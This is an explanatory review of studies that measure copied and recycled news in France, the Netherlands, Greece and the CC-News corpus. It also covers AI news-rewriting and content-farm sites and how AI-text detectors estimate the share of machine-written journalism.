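Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, compared about 2.5 million documents that French news organisations published online during 2013. These came from 86 outlets, including newspapers, broadcasters, online-only sites and AFP, plus the stories Reuters issued in French. The researchers used cosine similarity to group articles about the same event and kept groups with more than 10 documents from at least two outlets, leaving 25,215 events. Within each event, the software compared every article with all earlier ones and counted as copied any identical passage of at least 100 characters.

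By that test, 32.6% of the text was original. The median article was 14% original. About one in six articles had almost no original text, and 22% were entirely original. According to Cagé and colleagues, every original piece of text appeared three times on average, once from its producer and twice in copies.

The 32.6% covers only documents that belonged to an event, although the summary by Cagé and colleagues describes it as the share of "online content". That left out two-thirds of the documents. Most of those came from local newspapers, often on matters that nobody else covered, so there was less to copy. Cagé and colleagues also tried a looser definition of an event, which brought 53% of all the text into the analysis without changing the main results. Even if everything outside these more loosely defined events were original, the original share of all the text would be about 64%. That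 upper limit is not far below the 70.1% that Nicholls found. Much of the apparent difference between France and the English-speaking sites comes from what the researchers chose to count.

Most French copying was licensed use of agency text. Passages that had first appeared in another organisation's documents made up 61% of the average article, or 15.9% when text from AFP and Reuters was excluded. Only 3.4% of documents credited a rival organisation they had copied, although French law requires credit for such quotation.

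Cagé and colleagues describe the 16% as a lower bound because their software could detect only word-for-word copying. One of their results suggests that rewording was common. Mediapart, a subscription website known for investigations, was among the sources other outlets cited most but not among those they copied most. The researchers suggest that its articles were so long that rivals had to reword them.

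Another error pushes the figure upwards, though. If a ministry issued a statement and three newspapers printed it, the software would attribute the text to the first newspaper and count the other two as copying it. Cagé and colleagues recognised this and sorted the events by hand. In 84.5% of them, the news came from a public body, company, sports fixture or similar open source. The 16% is therefore a lower bound on the text outlets shared beyond agency copy, but not necessarily on the text they took from one another.

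The study also measured how long a second outlet took to publish an article after the first. The gap was within about four minutes in a quarter of events and less than 22 minutes in half. The average was 169 minutes because some stories spread slowly. Part of the speed came from sites that automatically posted selected AFP stories. When a news agency published first, a second article appeared within 11 minutes in half of events.

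Cagé and colleagues say that a quarter of stories were "reproduced" in under four minutes, but they measured only the time between two articles on the same event, which could be just as short if two reporters were watching the same football match. A better sign of copying is that faster articles were less original. The fastest twentieth averaged about 26% original text, and the slowest about 40%.

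### The Netherlands and Greece

Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*, looked for copy from ANP, the main Dutch news agency, in 247,161 news articles from 2014. The articles came from the print and online editions of three national newspapers and from Nu.nl, a popular news site with no print edition. They linked an article to an agency story if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 and the agency story appeared the same day or up to two days earlier. In a sample they checked by hand, most of the text in matched pairs was identical.

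Of the articles studied, 48.4% relied mainly on the news agency ANP. The share averaged 68% online and 23% in print. It was 75% at the website Nu.nl, while among printed papers it was 16% at the broadsheet de Volkskrant, 12% at the popular De Telegraaf and 48% at the free paper Metro. The overall figure is weighted towards online news because the websites published more than twice as many articles as the printed papers.

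For each linked pair, Boumans and colleagues then measured how much the newspaper had changed. They started with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They subtracted the difference in length, so that shortening a story did not count as work, and divided the result by the length of the article:

churnalism index = 1 − [distance − (agency length − article length)] ÷ article length

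Deleting "city" from the Elm Street sentence takes one edit and shortens it by one word, so the bracket is zero and the index is 1, the score for text taken entirely from the agency. Online articles averaged 0.87, which typically meant a shortened agency story with one or two words changed. Printed articles averaged 0.74. Nu.nl took more from ANP than any other outlet but scored only 0.72, so its staff must have reworked the copy more than other websites did.

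Most titles named ANP in at least nine out of ten articles that relied on it, and online editions credited it more often overall than printed ones. The exception was De Telegraaf, which never credited the agency in print or online. The researchers had expected a different pattern.

The Dutch percentages are hard to compare with those of Nicholls. Boumans and colleagues counted whole articles, so a story with 60% agency text would add a full article to their total. They also left out opinion, show business, lifestyle, weather, reviews and regional news, which probably excluded much of the newspapers' own writing. But an article that took only a few paragraphs from ANP fell below the 0.65 cut-off and counted as independent.

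Newspapers can rely on press releases without copying them. In work by the same team, Boumans (2017) estimated that a press release had prompted about one in ten Dutch newspaper articles about a sample of companies and campaign groups. But only three of 19,985 newspaper articles about organisations were copies of a release, so a search for identical text would have missed almost all the articles that releases had prompted.

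Archives can also leave out agency copy. Boumans and colleagues cite an American study by Weaver and Bimber (2008) of LexisNexis, a commercial archive of newspaper articles. Because of licensing agreements, LexisNexis stored an agency story only once, no matter how many papers had printed it, so it lacked half or more of the stories that major newspapers had run. Using that archive to measure recycling would have greatly underestimated it. Boumans and colleagues avoided this problem for the online articles by running a program that collected them from the websites every hour.

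Few studies of copied news cover several years. One is *A gatekeeper among gatekeepers* (Welbers, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2018), which compared the news agency ANP's influence on printed Dutch newspapers in 1996, 2008 and 2013. It found only a slight increase in print, but heavy dependence on the agency among online papers in 2013. The study tested whether recycling grew over time more directly than the Cardiff researchers could. Its results suggest that, at least in the Netherlands, recycling grew less because newspapers changed their habits than because readers moved to websites that used more agency copy.

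The Greek figures are the highest in this literature and come from the smallest sample. Saridou, Spyridou and Veglis (2017) examined 100 political articles from the ten most popular Greek news sites in autumn 2016 and judged only 9% original. Nicholls reports another of their results, that 56% of articles contained at least 40% recycled text. Saridou and her colleagues used a commercial plagiarism checker that matched 4-grams. It couldn't reliably show which site had published first, so they worked that out by hand. The study is evidence that Greek sites recycled political news heavily, but because it used short n-grams and only 100 articles on a single subject, 9% is not a reliable estimate for Greek news as a whole.

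### CC-News, 2017 to 2019

Metales and colleagues randomly sampled articles from CC-News, a public collection of news pages from the web. Their sample included 6,877 outlets, far more than the other studies covered. They took 5-grams from the first 2,000 characters of each article and used MinHash to find pairs from different outlets with an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6. This method linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy, and those articles formed 12,243 groups. Most groups contained just two outlets, but 165 contained more than ten.

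The share of articles with a near-copy changed little when the researchers varied their method. It was 19.9% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 17.4% with a cut-off of 0.7. Comparing only the first 1,000 characters gave 18.5%, and comparing whole articles gave 19.4%. Boilerplate, usually login pages or subscription notices, caused all the false matches among the pairs the researchers labelled. Deleting every line that occurred in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97%, but the share of articles with a near-copy stayed at 18.9%.

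Of the 123 labelled pairs in which the articles depended on each other, 42% shared an agency story and 33% came from outlets with the same owner. Another 18% came from licensed material such as columns and public radio stories, and 7% from press releases. One pair involved an outlet that had republished another's article. Two of the researchers relabelled 100 of the detected and comparison pairs without seeing the earlier labels or each other's. They agreed on whether the articles depended on each other in all 100 pairs, and on the exact category in 84. They most often disagreed about papers in the same group that had printed the same agency story, so the split between agency copy and shared ownership is approximate.

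Shared ownership matters much more here than in Nicholls's study because this collection covers thousands of smaller outlets, including many local titles that belong to chains and print each other's work. The twenty large national sites Nicholls studied include few sister papers.

The 18.9% is a minimum, since the sample held only about 28% of the CC-News collection. If an article had one near-copy in the collection, the sample had only a 28% chance of including it. With five near-copies, the chance of including at least one would be about 81%. The method is therefore good at finding stories that many papers reprinted but misses most stories that appeared in only two places. It also misses short briefs cut from long agency stories, since the difference in length lowers their Jaccard similarity.

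The program's 92% success rate applies only to lightly edited reprints. Metales and colleagues made these by removing the agency credit and first line and cutting the last 30% of each article, which leaves long stretches of text untouched. The British journalists in the METER collection often changed far more.

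## How AI news-rewriting sites work and how many there are

The text-matching studies found mostly licensed copying, which outlets have little reason to disguise. Websites that take stories without permission do have a reason to change the words, and reporters have documented many such sites since 2023. The operators have a language model reword stories from other outlets, then post the results, often under false bylines. Readers arrive through Google, and the sites earn money from automated advertising. Few cases have proof of every step, though, and some of the sites that people call AI content farms use AI for things other than rewriting.

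### Swapping words for synonyms

In September 2023, MSN, Microsoft's news website, ran an obituary of a former basketball player under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". Many readers blamed AI. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage* that the culprit was an "article spinner", a program that replaces words with synonyms so that stolen text looks new. Website operators had used spinners for more than a decade. This one presumably treated "useless" as a synonym for "dead", as in "dead battery".

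Seife traced the obituary to TalkBasket.net, a small specialist site whose version closely resembled one from the celebrity news site TMZ. TalkBasket wrote that "Hunter's talent led to his selection as the 56th overall pick". On MSN, this became "Hunter's expertise led to his choice because the 56th general decide". His 67 games became "67 video games", and his 17 points became "17 factors". The rewriting left the numbers and most names unchanged, although another MSN article turned General Motors into "Normal Motors".

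The word swaps changed some sentences more than others. The sentence about Hunter's selection shares no run of five words (a 5-gram) with TalkBasket's, but the next sentence kept a run of ten, from "games over two seasons" to "a career-high of 17". Text matching would therefore probably have linked the two obituaries. MSN had published dozens of similar articles within a week, on subjects from football to used cars, and nobody there seems to have noticed until the headline caused an outcry. Some years earlier, MSN had begun using algorithms instead of journalists to choose the stories on its homepage.

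Language models got rid of the bad English but can invent facts. Seife asked ChatGPT for an obituary of Hunter and got clean prose that mentioned a Brandon Hunter Foundation, a charity for which he could find no official record. An apparent news site called Kanwasinews9 also mentioned the foundation, crediting it with giving children "the hazard to be successful". "Hazard" is a spinner's substitute for "chance", so it looks as though someone had a chatbot write an obituary and then spun the result.

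### Sites that published chatbot error messages

In August 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, found 37 sites that used chatbots to reword stories from CNN, Reuters, the New York Times and other large outlets. NewsGuard identified the sites because each had published at least one article containing a chatbot's error message, such as "As an AI model I cannot rewrite this title." Gizmodo, which reported the findings, could not verify the list.

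The message is unusually good evidence because it shows that the operator used a chatbot and what the operator asked it to do, which AI-text detectors can't establish. It also shows that nobody read the article before it was published. NewsGuard thought some of the sites ran without any human involvement. One of them, WhatsNew2Day.com, appeared to have reworked a story from the technology site The Verge about advertisements running beside AI-generated news.

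The method is much worse for estimating how many such sites existed. It misses any operator who deleted the error messages and any whose chatbot never refused a request. NewsGuard thought there were probably hundreds more sites, if not thousands. The search was also more likely to find big, careless sites. If one article in a thousand carries a stray error message, a site with 5,000 articles would almost certainly have published at least one, while a site with 100 articles would have about a 10% chance. The 37 sites on the list are therefore a minimum, and they were probably not typical of the rest.

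Earlier content mills asked language models to write stories without source material. Supplying a finished article produced better results, according to NewsGuard, because the model was working from text that professional journalists had already written and edited. Rewriting an article this way also took no skill. Gizmodo asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to rewrite one of its own stories about a near collision between aircraft, and Bard produced a 258-word version. NewsGuard similarly had ChatGPT rewrite a New York Times article. Google and OpenAI both prohibited using their models for plagiarism, but they don't seem to have enforced those rules in these tests.

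NewsGuard also found advertisements from 55 large companies on 15 of the 37 sites. The companies probably didn't know, because automated systems place most such advertisements by matching them to individual readers, and the advertiser may never see the page.

### Familiar titles under new owners

A new website has no readers and no standing with search engines, so some operators buy an established one. Axios' *Philadelphia Weekly lives on as a "zombie" site* (2023) describes how Paradise Media, a digital marketing company, bought an alternative newspaper and used its site to publish advice about escort services and lists of the best local dentists. Decades of the paper's archives stayed online. Axios explains that zombie sites earn advertising income from nostalgia and search traffic. They can do this without AI or rewriting, but AI makes it much cheaper to keep them full of new articles.

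The fullest account of an AI news-rewriting business concerns Brown Brothers Media. Three brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, set it up in the early 2020s around a few brands, several of which they had founded. According to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the technology site Futurism, the company then began buying publications with an established speciality, such as space travel, parenting or business news. It filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by Futurism's count. Former insiders said it had fired a large share of its writers in 2024 as it took up generative AI. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) found that the company bought more sites as it relied more on AI. People still had some part in the work, since A.V. Club's *Read This*,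 a summary of the investigation, refers to the company's exploitation of writers in Southeast Asia.

Many of the bylines were fake. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reported that Space Daily, one of the sites the company had bought, ran articles under the name of an engineer who did not exist. Other sites in the network gave made-up writers false credentials as journalists and experts.

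Most of the company's readers seem to have come from Google. A follow-up by Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, described its articles appearing at the very top of Google News's "For You" tab, where Google picks stories for each user. The headlines were long and emotional, and the sites often published many slight variations on the same story, which pushed other outlets' reporting down the page.

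Brown Brothers Media claimed in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month. The figure comes from the company's own publicity, and Futurism pointed out that outsiders can't easily verify a site's traffic. It covers the whole network, whether or not AI wrote the page, and one person who opens ten articles adds ten views. Still, even a figure well below 50 million would be a lot of traffic for a company that few people had heard of.

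The company began deleting large amounts of material when reporters asked questions. Google gave the reporters only a general comment at first but appeared to act against the sites after the investigation came out in mid-September 2026. By the end of the month, Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. The deletions make it harder to measure what the network did, because researchers can no longer collect all of its material.

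Futurism accused the company of several practices, only some of which are AI rewriting. Plagiarism comes closest to it. Fabricated reporting and invented first-hand accounts don't recycle anyone's story. Publishing many variations on one story is recycling, though the company may have been recycling its own articles. The total of thousands of articles a month includes all of these, so it can't be used to count the rewrites of other outlets' stories.

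For months the local news site Billy Penn followed the websites of several regional papers, including the Northeast Times, the South Philly Review, the Lower Bucks Times and centraljersey.com. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, found that centraljersey.com credited recent stories to at least three former journalists who hadn't written them, and showed photographs of other people with their names. Steven Bassin, a sports reporter who had left almost four years earlier, found his name on an October 2026 article about Lionel Messi. Ken Downey Jr., who had left almost seven years earlier, said the biography on his page looked about right but the face wasn't his. Andrew Martins hadn't written for the papers since 2018, yet his page listed a July 2026 story about a stock market fall.

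Martins also found that most of his own work, including award-winning articles, was gone from the site. Centraljersey.com had served as the website for several papers, including the Princeton Packet, which dates from 1786. So the site had kept the names that gave it credibility but lost some of the reporting that had earned it. A newsroom with its own reporters would have had no need for false bylines. But they don't show whether a language model wrote the text, and they are even weaker evidence that the text came from another outlet's story. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen phrased their headline as a question and wrote only that the sites "may be" using AI.

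### The wrong Enfield

Local news sites can be easier to catch because their readers know the area. In November 2026 a site called London News North published a story about a school being converted into flats for older people in Enfield, a borough of north London, but the school is in Enfield, Connecticut. *A group of AI-generated local news websites* (Tameez, 2026) quotes Press Gazette's conclusion that the site appeared to have lifted the story from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut daily. London News North was one of a group of sites that confused British and American places with the same name.

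The mistake suggests how the site chooses its stories. A person who knew north London would have been unlikely to pick this one. A program probably searched for articles that mentioned Enfield and passed them to a language model, with nothing to indicate that this was a different Enfield from the one the site covered. The mistake also makes the source identifiable, much as PA's wrong tax year did for the Cardiff researchers, because nobody reporting independently on north London would have produced that story.

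The similarly named North London News went further. The Enfield Dispatch's *How AI is polluting the internet* accuses it of assembling articles from stories on other websites, including the Dispatch's own, and adding invented quotations, people, organisations and facts. One article took parts of a story from the Barnet Post, the Dispatch's sister paper. Press Gazette found that the article cited a journalist called Tom Harris of London Borough News, but neither he nor the publication exists. The article also named Rebecca Challice as a councillor at a meeting in Barnet, but she sits on Hertsmere Borough Council in Hertfordshire.

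The test that Metales and colleagues used to measure what a later article adds would count a fictitious reporter and a made-up quotation as new information. The article would therefore look more original than a faithful rewrite, although it was less accurate and just as dependent on the Barnet Post.

Other AI-written local sites take their material from public meetings rather than the press. South Shore News, near Boston, sells subscriptions to its coverage of municipal meetings in 19 communities. Kennedy (2026), in *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime*, noticed a sudden increase in AI-generated local outlets around the city in the autumn of 2026. In Colorado, Hutchins (2026), in *AI ‘newsroom’ coming to your town in Colorado?*, describes a company that offers franchises from $299 a month. Its AI covers a town's public meetings, and the local editor finds readers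 and sponsors. The company's founder, Paul Allen, who also started the genealogy business Ancestry.com, had earlier set up a site that collects transcripts of public meetings.

These ventures may compete with the local paper and may get things wrong. But a machine-written account of a council meeting, taken from the transcript, doesn't depend on another news article, and it could be the only account if no reporter attended. More sites like these would raise a count of AI news sites even if no more of other people's journalism were being rewritten.

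### Fifty-two articles in a day

Rewriting also happens at reputable outlets such as Quartz, a business news title. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that nearly all of its daily web articles appeared under a single byline. That byline was on at least 52 articles on 8 October, on subjects from dog breeds for children to cybersecurity. Waugh estimated the daily output at around 20,000 words, or a little under 400 words an article. An eight-hour day would allow about nine minutes for each. The provincial reporter whose diary Davies quoted had written 48 articles in a week.

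That pace is better evidence of heavy AI use than a detector's result for any one article. Waugh also had a detector result, from software called Made By Humans, which rated a Quartz feature as entirely AI-written. Waugh judged the website's content to be mostly rewrites from other sources. The site has published thousands of articles by the same writer, with no photograph, biography or email contact.

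Redbrick, a Canadian software company, bought Quartz in 2025, planning to use it alongside Paved, which helps newsletters make money. At the time, Quartz claimed more than a million newsletter subscribers. Unlike the website, the newsletters appear to contain original journalism, and the company has launched a six-part investigative podcast about AI. Waugh's explanation is that articles on the open web earn less as Google and social media send fewer readers, so the company has put its effort into newsletters and filled the website cheaply. Cheap rewriting can therefore make sense to a publisher even when web traffic is falling, whereas Brown Brothers Media depended on that traffic.

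The big American newspaper chains use AI too. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that McClatchy has used it at the Tacoma News Tribune, in Washington State, to rewrite local stories as clickbait for a national audience. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, has used it to create content for several very local sites in the Boston suburbs. Because the News Tribune also employs reporters, a list of suspicious websites would be unlikely to include it.

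### What puts a site on a list

NewsGuard (2026) counts a site as an AI content farm if AI produced a substantial part of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. NewsGuard once relied on error messages to find such sites, but it now uses detection software from Pangram Labs to estimate how much of a site is AI-generated, and its analysts review the results to remove false positives. On 12 March 2026 its list had 3,006 sites, more than double the number a year before, and NewsGuard put the growth at 300 to 500 sites a month.

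If the rate NewsGuard gave for March has held, the list would now have roughly 5,600 to 7,400 sites. But what that rate measures is uncertain. The list slightly more than doubled to 3,006 sites in a year, so it grew by an average of somewhere over 125 sites a month, less than half the March rate. Operators may have begun to launch sites much faster, or the Pangram software may have been finding sites that had existed for some time. NewsGuard published the figures to announce the new detection system, which it licenses to advertisers, and the announcement doesn't separate the two explanations.

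The counts of 37 sites in 2023 and 3,006 in 2026 measure different things, so the difference between them is not eightyfold growth in rewriting sites. The 37 were sites that had evidently asked a chatbot to reword articles. The 3,006 are sites that publish a lot of undisclosed AI text of any kind. NewsGuard's examples include false stories that seem to have started on the sites themselves. One site, News 24, claimed that Coca-Cola, which doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to end its sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. The page carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other well-known companies. Another 358 of the sites belong to a pro-Russian influence operation, whose purpose is political rather than commercial.

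The French count is much larger. In early 2024, Google Alerts began leading the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach to unfamiliar news sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. By July 2026 he had identified more than 15,000 such sites in French, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). Some of their articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, and others were AI paraphrases of work by real journalists. Many of the sites aimed to appear in Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google suggests to people without a search. Translations are also rewrites, and they are particularly hard to trace because they share hardly any words with the original.

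Manach's count of French sites is five times as large as NewsGuard's, which isn't limited to any country, probably in part because their methods differ. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites in Manach's count, through large link farms, which are groups of websites that link to one another to rank higher in search engines. An investigator who finds one site in such a group can follow the links to the others. NewsGuard's analysts check each site against three criteria, and because the company sells its list to advertisers, it has the most reason to look for sites that carry advertising. France may also have more of these sites than other countries, but the two counts aren't enough to tell.

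Both totals depend on how operators divide up their work. If fewer than 300 people run most of 15,000 sites, each has more than 25 on average. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, a summary of reporting for WIRED, mentions an entrepreneur in Serbia with over 2,000 sites, about two-thirds of NewsGuard's total for March. They include the site of Apple Daily, a famous Hong Kong newspaper. In Florida, WLRN (2026) reported on three supposed local news outlets that shared source code, and an analyst was "99% confident" that one operator managed them all. The outlets' lists of reporters also overlapped, and at least nine of the listed reporters had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. In *Sloperation Down*, Harrison Dupré reports that the operator in the South Florida case said a fake news site took a $10 domain name and less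 than 20 minutes. The number of sites can therefore rise steeply while the number of people behind them hardly changes.

Neither count measures how many articles the sites publish. NewsGuard describes typical content farms as producing dozens a day. If all 3,006 sites published two dozen a day, they would produce over two million articles a month, not far short of the 2.5 million documents that Cagé and colleagues studied for the whole of 2013. This is only an illustration, since many sites may be dormant and nobody has published a measured average output per site.

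The totals also don't measure audiences, which vary enormously. Brown Brothers Media claimed tens of millions of page views, while a site built in 20 minutes may be visited only by the software that indexes it. Adding a thousand such sites would raise NewsGuard's March total by a third but change almost nothing about what people read.

Neither number measures how much rewriting these sites do. NewsGuard's criteria cover authorship, disclosure and appearance, but not where the information came from. A site that summarised council meetings with AI and didn't disclose it would qualify, while one that openly used AI to reword every story in the local paper would not. Manach found translation and paraphrase on the sites he discovered, so his list is closer to a count of rewriting sites, but it doesn't give the share of articles that took their information from other people's articles.

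## How much news is written by AI

Counts of AI content farms leave out established newspapers that use a language model for some of their articles. To estimate how much news AI writes, researchers run AI-text detectors on large samples of articles and report the share flagged. That share includes human-written articles flagged by mistake, which can make up most of it when AI writes only a few articles in every hundred.

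### How detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers, programs trained on examples of human and AI writing until they can tell the two apart. Pangram, the classifier NewsGuard uses, divides an article into segments, estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each one, and labels the whole article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Classifiers work best on writing like their training examples, so they may miss AI text from a newer model or in another language.

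Other detectors need no labelled examples and instead measure how predictable a text is to a language model, which gives every possible next word a probability. After "The council voted to close the", "library" would get a much higher probability than "volcano". If three words in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the perplexity of the passage is the cube root of 1/0.01, or about 4.6. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their writing usually has a lower perplexity than a person's.

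Some human writing, such as a weather forecast, is predictable too, and some subjects make any text look surprising. Binoculars, a free detector, allows for this by using two models. It divides the text's perplexity by the perplexity of one model's predicted words at the same points, as scored by the other. A low ratio means the actual words are about as predictable as a machine's own choices, so Binoculars flags the text. Fast-DetectGPT similarly compares a text's words with alternatives a model might have chosen.

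### Testing detectors on old articles

A detector's recall is the share of AI-written texts it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of human-written texts it flags. To measure recall, researchers need texts they know a model wrote. False alarms are easier to measure. Hardly anyone used language models to write news before 2022, so a flag on an older article is almost certainly wrong.

Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (*Echoes of Automation*, 2025) ran Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and the commercial detector GPTZero on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025) checked Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) used pages that a public web archive collected between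 2019 and 2021.

| Detector | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Washington Post articles, 2012–2017 | 0.04% |
| GPTZero | Washington Post articles, 2012–2017 | 0.12% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Washington Post articles, 2012–2017 | 2.97% |
| Pangram 2 | Opinion articles in three national papers, 2022 | 0.10% |
| Pangram 4 | Web pages, 2019–2021 | 0.01% |
| Open Pangram (free version) | English-only web pages, 2019–2021 | 4.5% |

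Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human writing in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of ordinary English pages. The wrong flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them. A false alarm rate therefore applies only to the detector and kind of text it was measured on. A rate measured on national newspapers' opinion pages may be too low for a local paper's website, which has event listings and standard weather reports.

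Recall varies even more. On a benchmark made mostly with models from around 2023, Open Pangram and Binoculars each found a little over 70% of the fully AI-written English texts. But of the texts that people had written with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars only 34%.

Newer tools do better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Pangram 4.1 flagged 97% of fully AI-written texts and none of 9,687 human-written ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, did about as well when they simply asked it who had written each text.

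Text that a person wrote and a model then reworked was harder to detect. The best general-purpose models detected only 81% to 83% of these texts, and ProseLens, a free classifier, detected 46%. Some of the texts had changed by only a few words, which partly explains the misses. News stories reworded by a model belong in this group, so detectors probably miss more of them than of articles a model wrote from scratch.

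### American newspapers in summer 2025

Russell and colleagues carried out the largest study of AI use in newspapers. They started with a list of 6,175 American newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 with a working RSS feed, which lists a site's latest articles. About twice a week between 15 June and 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper, for a total of 186,507. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, so it detected some AI writing in 9.1%.

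Two of the study's authors work for Pangram Labs, which has an interest in its detector looking accurate. The researchers compared it with GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human-written. GPTZero gave the same label to 392 of the first group and 490 of the second. If those rates held for the whole collection, including the mixed articles, GPTZero would also have flagged about 9% of articles. About a fifth of those would be articles that Pangram had not flagged, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the total than for any single label.

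AI use was much higher at smaller papers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a print circulation of 100,000 or less, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. The gap comes mainly from a minority of small papers that use AI heavily. At the median small paper, Pangram flagged 2.9% of articles, compared with 1.8% at the median large one. The comparison includes only 24 large papers, and the researchers had circulation figures, mostly from 2019, for only about 55% of the articles. AI use also varied widely by owner. The rate was above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1% at Hearst.

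Weather stories had the highest rate of AI writing, at 27.7%, and stories about war had one of the lowest, at 4.3%. The rate was 8% for articles in English and 31% for articles in other languages, mostly Spanish. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, opinion articles were about six times as likely as news articles to contain AI writing, and most of the writers whose articles contained it were occasional contributors.

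The researchers found that only seven of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and 2 banned it. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, reported that an earlier check of 100 flagged articles had found five disclosures. The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found false claims, including invented quotations, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the others.

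### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector flags AI-written articles at a rate equal to its recall, and human-written articles at its false alarm rate. So the share it flags is:

flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Pangram Labs reports a false alarm rate of 0.001% on news, or one article in 100,000. At that rate, about two of the roughly 17,000 flagged American articles would be mistakes. With a recall of 97%, the estimated true share is (9.1 − 0.001) / (97 − 0.001), or 9.4%. Such a low false alarm rate is hard for outsiders to confirm, because even the test that found no false alarms in 9,687 human-written texts is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.03%. But the estimate hardly depends on the exact rate. The 0.10% rate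 from the 2022 opinion articles gives 9.3%, and even a rate of 2% would leave 7.5%. Recall matters more, since lowering it to 80% would raise the estimate to 11.4%.

The same correction removes most of a Turkish estimate. In *From Perceptions to Evidence*, Ozdemir (2026) collected articles that three large Turkish news outlets published in 2021 and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in the outlet's style, keeping the facts and length the same. Ozdemir trained a classifier on 3,600 of these texts, half originals and half rewrites, and held out others for testing. The classifier then labelled 300 articles a year from each outlet for 2023 to 2026 and flagged about 2.5% as rewritten or revised by AI.

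The classifier was 97.92% accurate on the test set. Ozdemir describes its performance as the same on both classes, which implies a false alarm rate of about 2.1% and a recall of about 97.9%. The classifier flagged about 90 of some 3,600 articles, or 2.5%. At those error rates, about 75 of the flags would be mistakes, and the true share of AI-written articles would be (2.5 − 2.08) / (97.92 − 2.08), or 0.4%.

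| Study | Flagged | False alarm rate | Recall | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, company's false alarm rate | 9.1% | 0.001% | 97% | 9.4% |
| American, rate on 2022 opinion articles | 9.1% | 0.10% | 97% | 9.3% |
| American, if the rate were 2% | 9.1% | 2% | 97% | 7.5% |
| Turkish, from reported accuracy | 2.5% | 2.08% | 97.92% | 0.4% |
| Turkish, from reported precision and recall | 2.5% | 0.62% | 98.78% | 1.9% |

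The last row is there because Ozdemir's test figures are inconsistent. The paper gives a precision (the share of flagged articles that really were rewrites) of 99.38% and a recall of 98.78%. These imply an accuracy of about 99%, not the reported 97.92%, and a lower false alarm rate. The test set also has only about 180 human-written articles, so a 2% false alarm rate means three or four mistakes, and the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

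The lack of any rise over time is another reason to doubt the estimate. The average for the three outlets was 2.9% in 2023 and 2.5% in January 2026, and it did not rise in between, although chatbots became far more common. A steady rate of false alarms would produce the same flat trend. The classifier may also have missed AI text, because it was trained on rewrites from one recent ChatGPT version using one set of instructions. Ozdemir acknowledges that nobody had confirmed who wrote the articles from 2023 onwards. The study therefore shows that a classifier can recognise ChatGPT's rewrites of Turkish news, but not that 2.5% of Turkish news is AI-written.

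### How the share has changed

The Pennsylvania State University study by Ansari and colleagues covers a longer period, from 2020 to November 2024. Its articles, about 40,000 in total, are opinion pieces from 25 national, local and college outlets and stories from local newspapers, television and radio. The researchers counted an article as AI-written only if at least two of their three detectors flagged it. This mostly protects the results from Fast-DetectGPT's 3% false alarm rate, because a second detector has to make the same mistake. The rule also misses some AI-written articles, and the count leaves out articles that GPTZero labelled as mixed.

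The share of opinion pieces that met this test began to rise in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out. From 2020–2022 to 2023–2024, it grew about tenfold at local outlets, more than eightfold at college papers, and least at national outlets. The timing is strong evidence that the increase is real, but its size is much less certain because the starting share was close to zero. If the detectors wrongly flagged 0.2% of the 2,475 local opinion pieces from the earlier period, that would be about five articles, and ten such errors instead of five would halve the measured increase. Some of the flagged radio and broadcast items were weather templates and subscription adverts, which may have involved no language model.

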